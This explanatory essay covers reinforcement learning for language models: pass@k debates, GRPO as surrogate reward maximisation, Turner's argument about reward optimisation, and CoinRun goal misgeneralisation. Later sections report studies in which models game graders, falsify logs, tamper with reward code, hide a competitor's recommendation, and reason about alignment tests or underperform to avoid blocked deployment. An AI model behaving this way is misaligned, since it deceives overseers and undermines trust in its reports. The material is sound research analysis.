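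Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses by reading each model's solutions to the hardest problems it solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had at least one correct chain of thought for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where a guess will rarely pass every unit test. Lucky guesses therefore probably explain part but not all of the crossover in mathematics.

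### Twelve steps at even odds

The "only upweights" argument has a problem even if every measured answer comes from valid reasoning. Suppose a problem takes twelve steps, a base model gets each step right half the time, and one wrong step ruins the answer. The model succeeds on average once in 4,096 tries. Its pass@256 is about 6%, so an experimenter who samples 256 answers will most likely see no correct ones.

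Now suppose training raises the success rate on each step to 95%. The model then solves the whole problem 54% of the time. Every update made steps more likely that the model could already take, but the result is a tool that solves the problem in about half of its attempts. Before training, a user would have needed thousands of attempts and a way to recognise the right one.

A model can get better at a twelve-step problem even if its training never includes a successful twelve-step answer. It solves a two-step problem made of the same kinds of step one time in four, which gives plenty of rewards. Because the network uses the same weights on both problems, the improvement can carry over to the longer one.

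A defender of the argument could reply that the base model already contained the twelve-step solution, which is true in the sense that the model gave it some probability. A language model turns scores into probabilities with a softmax, the exponential formula from the lookup-table example. The softmax never gives exactly zero, so every string of tokens has some probability, including every correct proof short enough for the model to write. A network with random weights also gives each of those proofs some probability.

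Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large *k*, even picking tokens uniformly at random would find a correct solution. They claim that base models succeed with realistic numbers of samples, such as 128 or 1,024. So the phrase "already in the base model" has no clear meaning without a stated number of samples. In the twelve-step example, pass@k is 6% at 256 samples, 22% at 1,024 and 91% at 10,000.

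Sampling settings also matter. Yue and colleagues used a common setting that discards the least likely tokens at each position, up to about 5% of the total probability. A solution that needs a discarded token can't appear under this setting, however many samples are taken.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, make the same argument with a five-step task, where raising the success rate of each step from 30% to 70% raises that of the whole task from 0.24% to 17%. They tested the argument on invented algebra problems. In one type, the model adds moves along a line, with distances written in base 7 and the digits replaced by letters. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models only on single operations, then tested them on chains of two to five operations.

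Before training, the models failed some of the chains in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6% of those chains at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on that group was about 60%. Their success on whole chains also correlated strongly with the product of their success rates on the separate steps.

Wang and colleagues are too strict on the base model when they treat 128 failed attempts as a lack of the capability. A model that succeeds on 0.24% of attempts, the rate in their example, would fail 128 times in a row about 73% of the time, yet it would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues could count the same problem as one the base model can solve, so the two groups could agree about every probability and still disagree about whether the trained model had a new capability.

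### Practising steps and practising combinations

Reinforcement learning can make a model more reliable at separate skills without teaching it to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on separate mathematical skills, then tested them on problems that required two of those skills together. The models often scored above 69% on the separate skills, but in almost all cases they failed to combine them.

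Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, found that reinforcement learning can teach a language model to combine skills when the training problems require combining them. They invented functions that transform strings of letters and taught a model to predict the output of each one. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the output of another. The model learned to handle pairs it had not practised and chains of more than two functions. It could also combine skills in a different task if it had already learned that task's separate skills. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results.

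When Yuan and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning only on single functions, it became very good at those functions but still failed to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on separate skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them, while training on the combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

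These results seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, whose models solved chains of operations after practising only single ones. This is possibly because their chains were long sums, which the models presumably knew how to work through one operation at a time. The main obstacle would then have been unreliable arithmetic, whereas in *OMEGA* a model also had to work out how to combine the two skills.

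*Select and Improve* (2026) supports a version of this explanation. It trained models on problems in finite-field arithmetic and gave some models examples of two-part problems before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then extended those models' ability to problems with three to five parts. Models that had the separate skills but had seen no examples that combined them didn't improve at all. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning can teach composition when the model has only the separate skills. The results may differ because the models had learned different amounts of composition in earlier training, which is hard to establish for a model trained on a large part of the internet.

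### A grammar in which every step can be checked

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided that difficulty by training a small transformer from scratch, so they knew everything it had seen. Its training text consisted of chains of simple rewriting rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for reducing a long string to a particular letter. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter.

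The model could write at most 256 tokens. Solving the harder problems one rule at a time would have exceeded that limit, so the model needed shortcuts. A valid shortcut might combine the two rules above and replace "bae" directly with "a". The earlier training text contained no such shortcuts.

The experimenters tested the model on five levels of difficulty, with 16 problems at each level. Before reinforcement learning, it solved none of the problems on the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. Afterwards, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. During training, it first got better at the simple rules. It began to use many valid shortcuts only after thousands of training steps, and then reused them on other problems.

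Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with a method that keeps only the model's successful answers and trains it to imitate them. The model trained by imitation improved faster at first and then stopped improving. It also tried many shortcuts, but most were invalid. A successful answer can contain a useless or invalid step, which the model then learns to copy. GRPO also lowers the probability of failed answers to the same problem, so a step that is more common in failures than in successes tends to become less likely.

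This is good evidence that upweighting and downweighting can build a procedure that the starting model almost never used. But the token limit made the result easier to get, because it ruled out the model's ordinary method on the hard problems. The researchers got a similar result with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits. After GRPO, it found within 16 attempts valid compressed solutions that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before training.

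### Problems gained and problems lost

Abdulsalam and colleagues also cite *ProRL* (2025), which argues that much longer reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. But in Yue and colleagues' experiment, tripling the length of training lowered pass@256. Longer training is therefore not enough by itself, and the range of training problems may also matter.

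A single pass@k score can also hide gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. The model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a growing number of others, so the total number solved could fall despite the gains.

Some of this movement would happen without any training. A model that solves a problem once in 500 tries on average has a 60% chance of failing all of its first 256 tries and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256. Chance is less likely to explain another result in the paper, where pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's when the researchers restricted training updates to the hardest group of problems.

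These losses matter in practice because, as *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out, repeated attempts and a good checker are most useful on problems that a model solves only occasionally. The paper recommends that researchers report which problems the base model solved and the trained model no longer solves. Wang and colleagues found that their Llama and Gemma models also became worse at some individual operations they had previously done well.

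### One update, described as reweighting and as maximisation

Part of the trade-off between pass@1 and pass@k comes from the number that developers choose to increase. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, work out which number that is for several algorithms. Let *p* be the probability that the model solves a particular problem. Let *g*₊ be the average gradient of the log-probability over its right answers, and *g*₋ the average over its wrong ones. The exact gradient of *p* is

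$$\nabla p=p(1-p)\,(g_+-g_-)$$

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(p(1 − p)), so its update for the problem is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,(g_+-g_-)$$

That describes GRPO as reweighting, since it pushes right answers up and wrong ones down, by an amount that depends on how often the model succeeds. But the same expression is also the gradient of

$$F(p)=2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

because the derivative of *F* with respect to *p* is 1/√(p(1 − p)), and multiplying this by ∇p gives the GRPO update. So GRPO can equally be described as maximising *F*, which Thrampoulidis and colleagues call a surrogate reward. The match holds for large groups of answers when PPO-style clipping is inactive and there is no extra penalty for drifting from the starting model.

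The second description makes it easier to see that GRPO gives more weight to some improvements than to others that add the same amount to expected reward. Raising *p* from 1% to 2% on a hard problem increases *F* by 0.083, while raising it from 50% to 51% on an easier one increases *F* by only 0.020.

Developers can go further and train for pass@k itself. Its gradient is

$$\nabla\,\text{pass@}k=k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p$$

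With *k* = 8, this multiplies the ordinary gradient by about 7.5 for a problem the model solves 1% of the time, and by 0.06 for one it solves half the time. The method is still a policy gradient that reweights sampled answers, but it gives far more weight to rare successes. The fall in pass@256 under ordinary RLVR therefore does not establish a limit on what upweighting can do in general.

The two descriptions of GRPO are mathematically equivalent, so choosing the word "upweights" over "maximises" can't settle whether a model has gained an ability. The algebra also gives no reason to think that the trained network represents an arcsine.

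### The dispute in 2026

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the debate unresolved and says the result depends on how close the base model already is to solving the task. Reinforcement learning mostly makes the model more consistent where it already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence. Yuan and colleagues likewise think Yue and colleagues' finding applies to tasks on which the base model already has a decent pass@k.

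*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) looks inside the models and concludes that RLVR improves behaviour by changing the final distribution of outputs, without reshaping how the models represent errors in arithmetic. If that holds up, it limits what we can claim training adds inside the network. Training could still add abilities in the practical sense, because the model in the twelve-step example could go from 0.02% to 54% without any new internal representation of its mistakes. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* attributes much of the improvement on unfamiliar tasks to new combinations of familiar steps, which is compatible with both findings.

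In the study of long tasks described earlier, R1, a reasoning model built from DeepSeek-V3 with reinforcement learning, got much further than DeepSeek-V3 did without written reasoning. One such system is enough to refute the claim that a model trained by upweighting can't carry out a long task. But the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning supplied the ability, because R1 also wrote out its reasoning and its developers had first fine-tuned it on example solutions.

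To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers need to test a model immediately before and after that stage, with the same instructions, limit on reasoning length and number of samples. Much of the published work does this, but Wen and colleagues note that the cost has kept most studies to models of 32 billion parameters or fewer. Outsiders usually can't run this comparison on the strongest commercial systems because they can't obtain the model from before reinforcement learning.

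## The inference from reward training to reward maximisation

People who think reinforcement learning "only upweights" answers tend to underestimate what it can produce. A more familiar high-level description, in which the trained system is an agent that maximises reward, leads people to overestimate what it can produce. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, defines the subject as learning which actions to take in which situations "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) opens with that definition and disputes what people infer from it.

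The definition works well as a statement of the problem. Like Marr's computational level, it describes what an ideal solution would achieve and leaves open whether the trained network maximises anything.

Bostrom went further in *Superintelligence*, where he considered programs that gradually build up an evaluation function, such as a backgammon program that gets better at judging positions. In his view, such a program improves its estimates of how useful each position is, but its final goal, insofar as it has one, is always "to maximize future reward". He took reward to be a special percept that the agent receives from its environment. He thought wireheading was a likely outcome, because an agent with a good enough model of the world could work out that it can produce this percept in other ways, such as by taking over its source.

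Applied to a network trained by policy gradient, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Training adjusted the network to get more reward.
2. So the network chooses its actions in order to get reward.
3. So it will find the best way to get reward, which may be to seize the signal.

These steps go from "optimised for" to "optimising for" to "optimal for". The premise is true, apart from technicalities such as the missing discount factor. But Bostrom's description doesn't quite fit the Breakout network, which never receives the reward as an input.

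### Whether a network trained on reward chooses for reward

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. If its task were eating pizza, it would rather get the reward without eating pizza than eat pizza without getting the reward.

Turner thinks the word "reward" makes the inference seem more natural than it is, because it suggests something pleasant that anyone would want. He proposes "cognition-updater" instead. Suppose a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens some of the computations that led to the action, probably something like "if there is rubbish in the middle of the view, grab it". Later the AI learns, correctly, that the button triggers these updates. Turner asks why it would then want to press the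 button, since its training has strengthened computations about rubbish and none about getting updated.

The usual reply is that training selects for high reward, so it must favour networks that seek reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always goes along with reward. If the goal is always the only red object, as with the red doors in the maze, training also selects for reaching red objects.

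Reward enters the REINFORCE update formula only as the number R(τ) for each sampled trajectory. If two reward functions give the same number to every trajectory sampled in training, then the same random draws lead to the same updates and the same final weights. "Reach the goal", "reach the red object" and "make the number in the reward register go up" could be three such functions. The trained network can't depend on which of them the programmer had in mind. Its behaviour in situations where the functions would give different rewards depends on other things, such as its architecture and what it had already learned.

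Turner also compares training with evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes and produced people who mostly care about other things. This example refutes the general rule that selecting for X produces an agent that pursues X, but it gives little idea of how often the rule fails in machine learning.

Turner goes beyond criticising the inference and predicts that reward will not be the main thing a trained agent values, though it may be a weaker, secondary value. This prediction needs its own support, because an invalid argument can still have a true conclusion. One of his footnotes counts slightly against the prediction. He thinks most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure, though he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signals.

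### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game in which a character starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used it to separate what a network was rewarded for from what it pursued. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which also ended the level. The researchers used PPO to train networks on automatically generated levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the networks on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place.

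The networks still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end. During training, "get the coin" and "get to the end" had earned the same reward, so the reward did not favour either one. "Go right" was apparently easier to learn. Further tests suggested that the networks had more likely learned "go right" than "go to the wall".

A character that runs to the right will sometimes touch the coin by accident, so the results need a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained a network on 100,000 levels in the same way and tested it on 50,000 new levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that chose at random among moving right, jumping right and moving down-right got it in 55.50%. The trained network could have done slightly better just because it was better at staying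 alive. In one level, it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which a policy that couldn't see the coin would miss it. Their networks missed the coin somewhat less often than that, so the coin may have influenced them a little.

Training on levels where the two goals required different behaviour fixed the problem in this game. Langosco and colleagues found that networks pursued the coin much more often when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the network then found coins anywhere.

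Armstrong and colleagues tried to resolve the ambiguity without any new rewards. Their algorithm compared unlabelled pictures from the new levels with the training data and produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the end. A person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The algorithm belongs to a company and its details are secret, so outsiders can't easily check the result. But the design illustrates how little the original reward left open, since one answer from a person could settle it.

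The CoinRun networks are a clear counterexample to the claim that a network must pursue the reward it was trained on, but they are poor evidence about whether a more capable system would pursue reward for its own sake. Their only input was the pixels of one game, and nothing in those pixels would have led them to represent a reward signal or a grader.

### A reward that training never samples

Even if a network does pursue reward, it won't necessarily find the best way to get it. Suppose a program chooses between two trajectories. The ordinary one earns 1, and the other, which exploits a bug in the scoring, earns 1,000. At the start, the program takes the second with a probability of one in a billion. The chance that a million episodes of training will include it even once is

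$$1-(1-10^{-9})^{10^6}\approx 0.001$$

or about 0.1%. In the other 99.9% of training runs, the reward of 1,000 has no effect on the weights, and training would have gone exactly the same way if the bug had been worth nothing. The best policy earns 1,000 per episode, and the trained one earns 1. To have an even chance of sampling the bug once, the program would need about 693 million episodes.

Someone who reasons from "the agent maximises reward" would expect the trained program to exploit the bug. They would be overestimating what the program can do, because it almost certainly never came across the bug.

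Finding the trajectory is the hard part, since learning it could be quick. If the policy is a two-entry lookup table trained with a step size of 0.01, sampling the trajectory once under plain REINFORCE would raise its probability from one in a billion to about a third. Under PPO, which limits how far one batch can move the policy, one sample might leave the probability almost unchanged.

Theorems that guarantee the best policy don't help much with a training run of this length. They hold for exact updates, which average over every possible trajectory, including those never sampled. In the two-entry table, exact updates would take about 50 million steps to reach the bug.

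Turner makes the same point about value iteration, a method that estimates the value of every situation and repeatedly passes high values back to the situations that lead to them. If taking cocaine on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, value iteration would eventually produce a policy of travelling there. But real agents don't try everything, and an AI that did would soon destroy itself.

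However, the starting probability can be misleading, because practice on other tasks can make each step more likely, as with the twelve-step problem. If the exploit consists of nine choices, raising the probability of each from a tenth to one half raises the probability of the full exploit from one in a billion to 1 in 512. A further million episodes would then include it nearly 2,000 times. Oliver Sourbut made the general point, in a comment under *Reward is not the optimization target*, that training can't reinforce an action that has never been tried, except as a side effect of generalisation.

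A system that plans is another exception, because it can choose something it has never done. A Go program plays winning moves in positions no one has seen before. Bostrom's argument was about agents that understand the world well enough to think of seizing the reward, and such an agent wouldn't need to have stumbled on the idea in training. The sampling argument is reassuring about a network that has learned only habits, but much less so about one that already plans in order to get reward, which is why the second step matters so much.

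### Replies to Turner

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defended the second step in the comments under Turner's essay. He argued that if a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to get more reward than trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should usually favour it. A system might learn to value the task instead if completing the task and getting reward always coincided in training, but Christiano called this "an extremely strong condition". In the same thread, Lukas Finnveden gave the example of an AI trained on human ratings, which can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the rater will like.

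Suppose the answer key is wrong for 5% of the problems in a set of mathematics exercises. A network that solves every problem correctly gets an average reward of 0.95, and one that gives whatever answer the grader will accept gets 1. Because the two behaviours get different rewards on some trajectories, the argument that training can't distinguish them no longer applies. The updates favour the second behaviour if the network can predict the grader's mistakes and sometimes samples the answers that exploit them.

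CoinRun gives Christiano some support, because rare exceptions in training were enough to redirect the networks from the end of the level to the coin. Perhaps a small share of badly graded tasks could similarly redirect a network from the task to the grader. But Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then varied how far from the corner the cheese could be. The networks kept using the location as a guide until the cheese could be quite far from the corner, even though this sometimes led them to the wrong place. So we can't assume that a few exceptions will always be enough.

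Steven Byrnes, who also replied to Christiano, thought other features of training could outweigh a slightly higher reward. Regularisation techniques, for example, discourage some solutions regardless of how well they score. He also thought an agent that had come to like completing tasks might deliberately avoid experiences that would change what it likes.

Turner illustrated this kind of avoidance with an agent that has always earned a reward of 1 for getting raspberries. A blueberry worth 100 is at the end of a maze. The agent predicts that getting the blueberry would update it to seek blueberries in future, and so collect fewer raspberries, so it stays out of the maze. Jacob Cannell objected that an agent able to predict the update must also be able to predict the reward, and that any sensible planner would go for the blueberry. He was willing to bet that EfficientZero, a program that plans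 with a learned model, would go for it.

Each of them assumes what the agent pursues. Turner's agent uses its predictions to get raspberries, while EfficientZero uses its own to get reward because its programmers built it to plan that way. Turner's example shows that a capable agent could turn down a high reward, but it doesn't show which kind of agent training will produce.

Another reply, from the debate over Turner's 2024 essay, is that a policy gradient can produce a network that contains its own reward-seeking algorithm. The recurrent networks that play new slot machines with frozen weights are an example, because they take the latest reward as an input. Suppose that after training, the experimenters rig two machines so that one pays out coins but sends the network a reward of 0, and the other pays nothing but sends a reward of 1. A network that has learned to repeat a choice after a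 reward of 1 and switch after a reward of 0 will settle on the second machine.

That network chooses reward over the task when the two conflict, so it arguably counts as a reward optimiser under Turner's definition, which doesn't require an agent to represent reward or search for it. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradients such as REINFORCE and PPO, but these methods can also train the slot machine network. The network received reward as an input, and nothing else indicated which machine to choose, so following reward was the obvious thing to learn. A language model usually gets no such input while answering, though it may be able to guess what a grader will reward.

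### Programs that search for reward, and ideal agents

For some programs, "it searches for reward" describes code that people wrote. AlphaZero has a network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a hand-written search that uses both to look ahead. A win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, whatever the margin. In Go, programs of this type are known for giving up territory when they are ahead if that makes the win safer. We would expect this if the search follows the reward rather than a habit that usually accompanied reward, such as capturing stones.

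Turner disagreed even about AlphaZero. In the thread under his 2024 essay, he argued that the search relies on learned estimates, so the whole system may pursue something that was only correlated with winning in the past. His opponent replied that a longer search reaches more finished games, which the rules score correctly, so errors in the estimates eventually stop mattering. That is true with unlimited search, but a program with a few seconds per move still depends heavily on its estimates.

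Describing AlphaZero as maximising reward seems fair but adds little. The program's model of the world contains only the board, so it can't evaluate ways of tampering with the score. The descriptions "it maximises reward" and "it tries to win at Go" therefore predict the same moves.

Commenters also cited DreamerV3, a program that learns a model of its environment, including the rewards, and trains its policy on trajectories that the model generates. This makes the training procedure stronger because the policy gets far more practice than it could in the real environment alone. Once trained, however, the policy network chooses actions directly, without searching through the model. Whether that network pursues reward is still an open question.

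Chan thought it understandable that other researchers have reasoned about ideal agents. The best-known is AIXI, a mathematical construction that no computer could run. It considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Turner agrees that AIXI would take over its own reward signal, but he knows of no real training method whose results approach AIXI in the limit.

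In the scoring bug example, the best policy exploits the bug, so a designer who works out that policy will discover the flaw in the reward function, perhaps before any program does. The designer still won't know whether a particular training run will find the bug. That becomes more likely with longer training, more transferable skills or better planning, so working out the best policy matters more as systems improve. Turner accepts a version of this argument. He thinks it is useful to ask which policies would score highest, mostly to come up with possible failures, and then to check whether training could plausibly produce them.

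### Names that claim too much and names that hide too much

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers were misleading themselves with the names they gave to parts of their programs. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, he called names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL "wishful mnemonics", because they can easily lead a programmer to believe that the program understands something or has a goal. He suggested giving a procedure a name like G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood.

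"Reward" is often a wishful mnemonic. In REINFORCE, it is a number that multiplies a gradient, and if it were called a "multiplier", hardly anyone would find it obvious that the network must want it.

Turner's replacements also have problems. "Cognition-updater" implies that the network has cognition. His essay originally described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it, but he corrected this in November 2022 because it isn't true of policy gradients in general. In the two-weight Breakout example, one update made a rewarded move less likely.

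Names can also understate what they describe. *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, a post on LessWrong, uses the long phrase in its title to mean neural networks, and remarks that "some authors call" them other names "for some reason". It calls reinforcement learning "success-antecedent computation boosting". The post reads like a parody, but its author explained in the comments that it had a serious purpose, which was to convey how much the picture of deep learning in standard textbooks differed from the one the author had formed over years of reading LessWrong.

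The plain description does clarify some things. According to the post, DQN's designers took Q-learning, a method about two decades old, and replaced its table of values with a function approximator that gives similar estimates for similar situations. News reports could give the impression that a digital brain had taught itself to play video games. The post also points out that a straight line fitted by minimising squared error doesn't represent squared error, so we shouldn't expect every network to contain a representation of its training objective.

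But a network can compute things that a line can't, and the new name, "function approximator", makes this easy to forget. One commenter under the post objected that it leaves out how the network computes the function. Looking ahead would probably help a network approximate good chess moves, for example, so training might well find a network that looks ahead. Another commenter thought the phrase makes most people picture a curve drawn through points on a graph, and would have preferred a meaningless word like "blipblop", which is close to McDermott's advice. A third complained that the argument restated the familiar "just" fallacy.

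The post concedes that a function approximator could implement an agent, since functions are so general, but says it is more likely that someone will deliberately build an agent with function approximators as parts. As an example of how that could go wrong, it describes a system designed like AlphaZero that learns to predict how its actions will change a bank balance and searches for actions that increase it. If the search discovers that theft or fraud works, the system will do more of it. This prediction depends on describing the system as one that searches for ways to increase the balance, but doesn't require a hidden agent inside the function approximator.

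## Experiments on whether trained models pursue reward

In 2022 Turner predicted that reward would not be the main thing a trained agent values. Language models have since become known for cheating on coding tests, usually called "reward hacking", and people have asked him whether this refutes the prediction. The term suggests that it does, but people use it for several kinds of behaviour, and a model can show one without the others.

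### Specification gaming, reward-seeking and reward optimisation

Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that sorts lists, and a grader runs the function on ten test lists. The model writes a function that returns ten stored answers instead of sorting. This is specification gaming, scoring well with a solution that nobody intended. It reveals little about the model's goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that always adds a line of code to skip difficult tests. Training could reinforce that habit in a model that never considers how anyone will score its work.

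A model is reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A "belief" here is just information that the model can recall and act on. The full paper on the same work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), defines a grader as anything that scores or monitors the model, during or after training. A reward-seeking model can still behave well. For example, it will write a real sorting method if it believes that the grader rewards one.

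Turner's reward optimiser puts reward before the task. Given access to the recorded score, it would raise the score and leave the lists unsorted rather than write a good sorting function and score nothing.

An experimenter can distinguish a habit of gaming from reward-seeking by changing only what the model believes about the grader. If the model believes that the grader reads the code and rejects stored answers, it will go on storing answers if it has a fixed habit, but start writing code that sorts if it is a reward-seeker. To find a reward-seeker, the experimenter has to make the reward and the task conflict in many different settings.

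### Gaming is common and tampering is rare

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model would tamper with its own reward. They trained a version of Anthropic's Claude on tasks that rewarded increasingly serious misconduct, starting with flattery, and then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. The model rewrote that code in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Turner counts this in favour of his prediction, because the model hardly ever tampered even though the training was meant to lead towards it. But the rate was not zero, and a 2024 result is a poor guide to later models, which seem to be more aware of how companies train and test them.

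Specification gaming is much more common. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something unintended. In one, the model must summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty. The scoring code checks only that every summary exists and has the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed the empty file, read the scoring code and made up a summary.

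Every frontier model in the study gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often and the two Claude models least often. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking may not hold for current models.

The more lasting result comes from four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning on reasoning. The second model always gamed more, at a rate 32% to 170% higher than the first. (A rise of 170% would take a rate of 10% to 27%.) On average, the rate roughly quadrupled in the coding settings and rose by 43% in the others. Some of the increase reflects ability, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

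Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, deliberately produced a larger increase in cheating by training gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on coding tasks with exploitable graders. On test problems whose unit tests contradict the instructions, so that a model can pass only by cheating, its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. Versions first trained to follow a rule against gaming evaluations also learned to cheat on such problems.

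These figures show what models did but not why. A few of Nishimura-Gasparian's settings come closer to testing for reward-seeking, because they compare behaviour under different incentives. In one, an email assistant decides which messages the user should read. The researchers measured how much more often it hid a colleague's recommendation of a better email assistant than a similar recommendation of a better Slack assistant. A model that pursues high ratings has a reason to hide only the first message. But a model that tries to avoid being replaced would have the same reason, even if it did not pursue ratings.

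### Reasoning about graders during o3's training

Language models now write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers can check it for references to graders. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya did this in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 post for OpenAI. In tabletop games, metagaming means using knowledge from outside the game to decide what a character does. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the word for reasoning about grading or oversight outside the scenario in the prompt.

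One study examined part of the reinforcement learning that OpenAI used to improve the capabilities of its model o3, before any safety training. The share of answers mentioning that the model might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests, although the training included no alignment tasks. That share stayed at zero on tests of engineering skill. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test. The model also wrote more about "reward" and searched its files for a grader more often.

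Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in metagaming. In a test called Log Falsification, where the model has a motive to falsify records, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length. Incentives did make a difference. When the experimenters told the model in a question-answering test that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, remarks about being in an evaluation became much more common over training. There was no such increase when they told it that scoring below the threshold would block deployment.

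Misbehaviour did not always increase with this reasoning. In another test, the model fills in a private survey that will help decide its future powers. A safety board then asks for a copy and will refuse the upgrade if the answers seem too power-seeking. Over training, the model reasoned more about oversight and what might earn a reward, but the rate of misbehaviour ended close to its starting level, which was already high. Successful reward hacking in the training tasks remained very rare throughout.

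The two also came apart in different ways between the end of this training and the release of o3, when OpenAI added safety training.

| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misconduct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering with a reason to underperform | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Log Falsification | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

On a third test, an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%. The large fall on Log Falsification is hard to interpret because the model may have learned to be honest for good reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its thoughts about graders. OpenAI was still working on ways to distinguish these explanations.

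Even an explicit mention of reward is ambiguous. Turner points out that when a model writes "to get higher reward, I should do X", it might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating something it has read about AI, or pursuing reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake. A model can also reason about its grader at length and then ignore the grader's criteria.

### Two copies of a model with opposite beliefs

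Højmark's team, at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore changed the model's beliefs about its grader and measured how it behaved. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is the obvious way to do this, but it may make a capable model suspect a test. When the researchers tried it on GPT-5.5, the model favoured the grader's preference by 19 and 40 percentage points in two comparisons. After they added a line labelling the task "subtle_bug", the model went against the grader's preference by 9 and 5 points in the same comparisons.

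Researchers fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, academic papers and company memos. One set might describe a world in which OpenAI's automatic grader gives higher scores to Python code that uses list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list. A for-loop, the usual alternative, takes several lines but is equally correct. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show a model acting on that information, so a model can't learn the behaviour by imitating them.

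One set of documents isn't enough, because a model that learns that the grader likes comprehensions might infer that users like them too, and write them to please users. In an early trial, the researchers tested a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading documents about a fictional EU law that required comprehensions, the model reasoned that the leadership must support the law and began to use comprehensions.

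The researchers therefore set the grader against another party in every experiment and trained two copies of each model. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a feature *f* and the other party prefers the alternative, ¬*f*. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. If *G* stands for the grader, *D* for the other party and *R* for how often the code contains *f*, then

$$\text{grader gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

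Suppose one copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time when the grader prefers them, and the other copy uses them 30% of the time when the grader prefers loops. The gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that uses comprehensions 80% of the time regardless of anyone's preference has a gap of zero, and a model that follows the other party's preference has a negative gap.

Percentage points understate changes near 0% or 100%, where a rate has little room to move, so many of the results use log-odds. If the two rates in that formula are *a* and *b*, the gap on this scale is

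$$\ln\frac{a}{1-a}-\ln\frac{b}{1-b}$$

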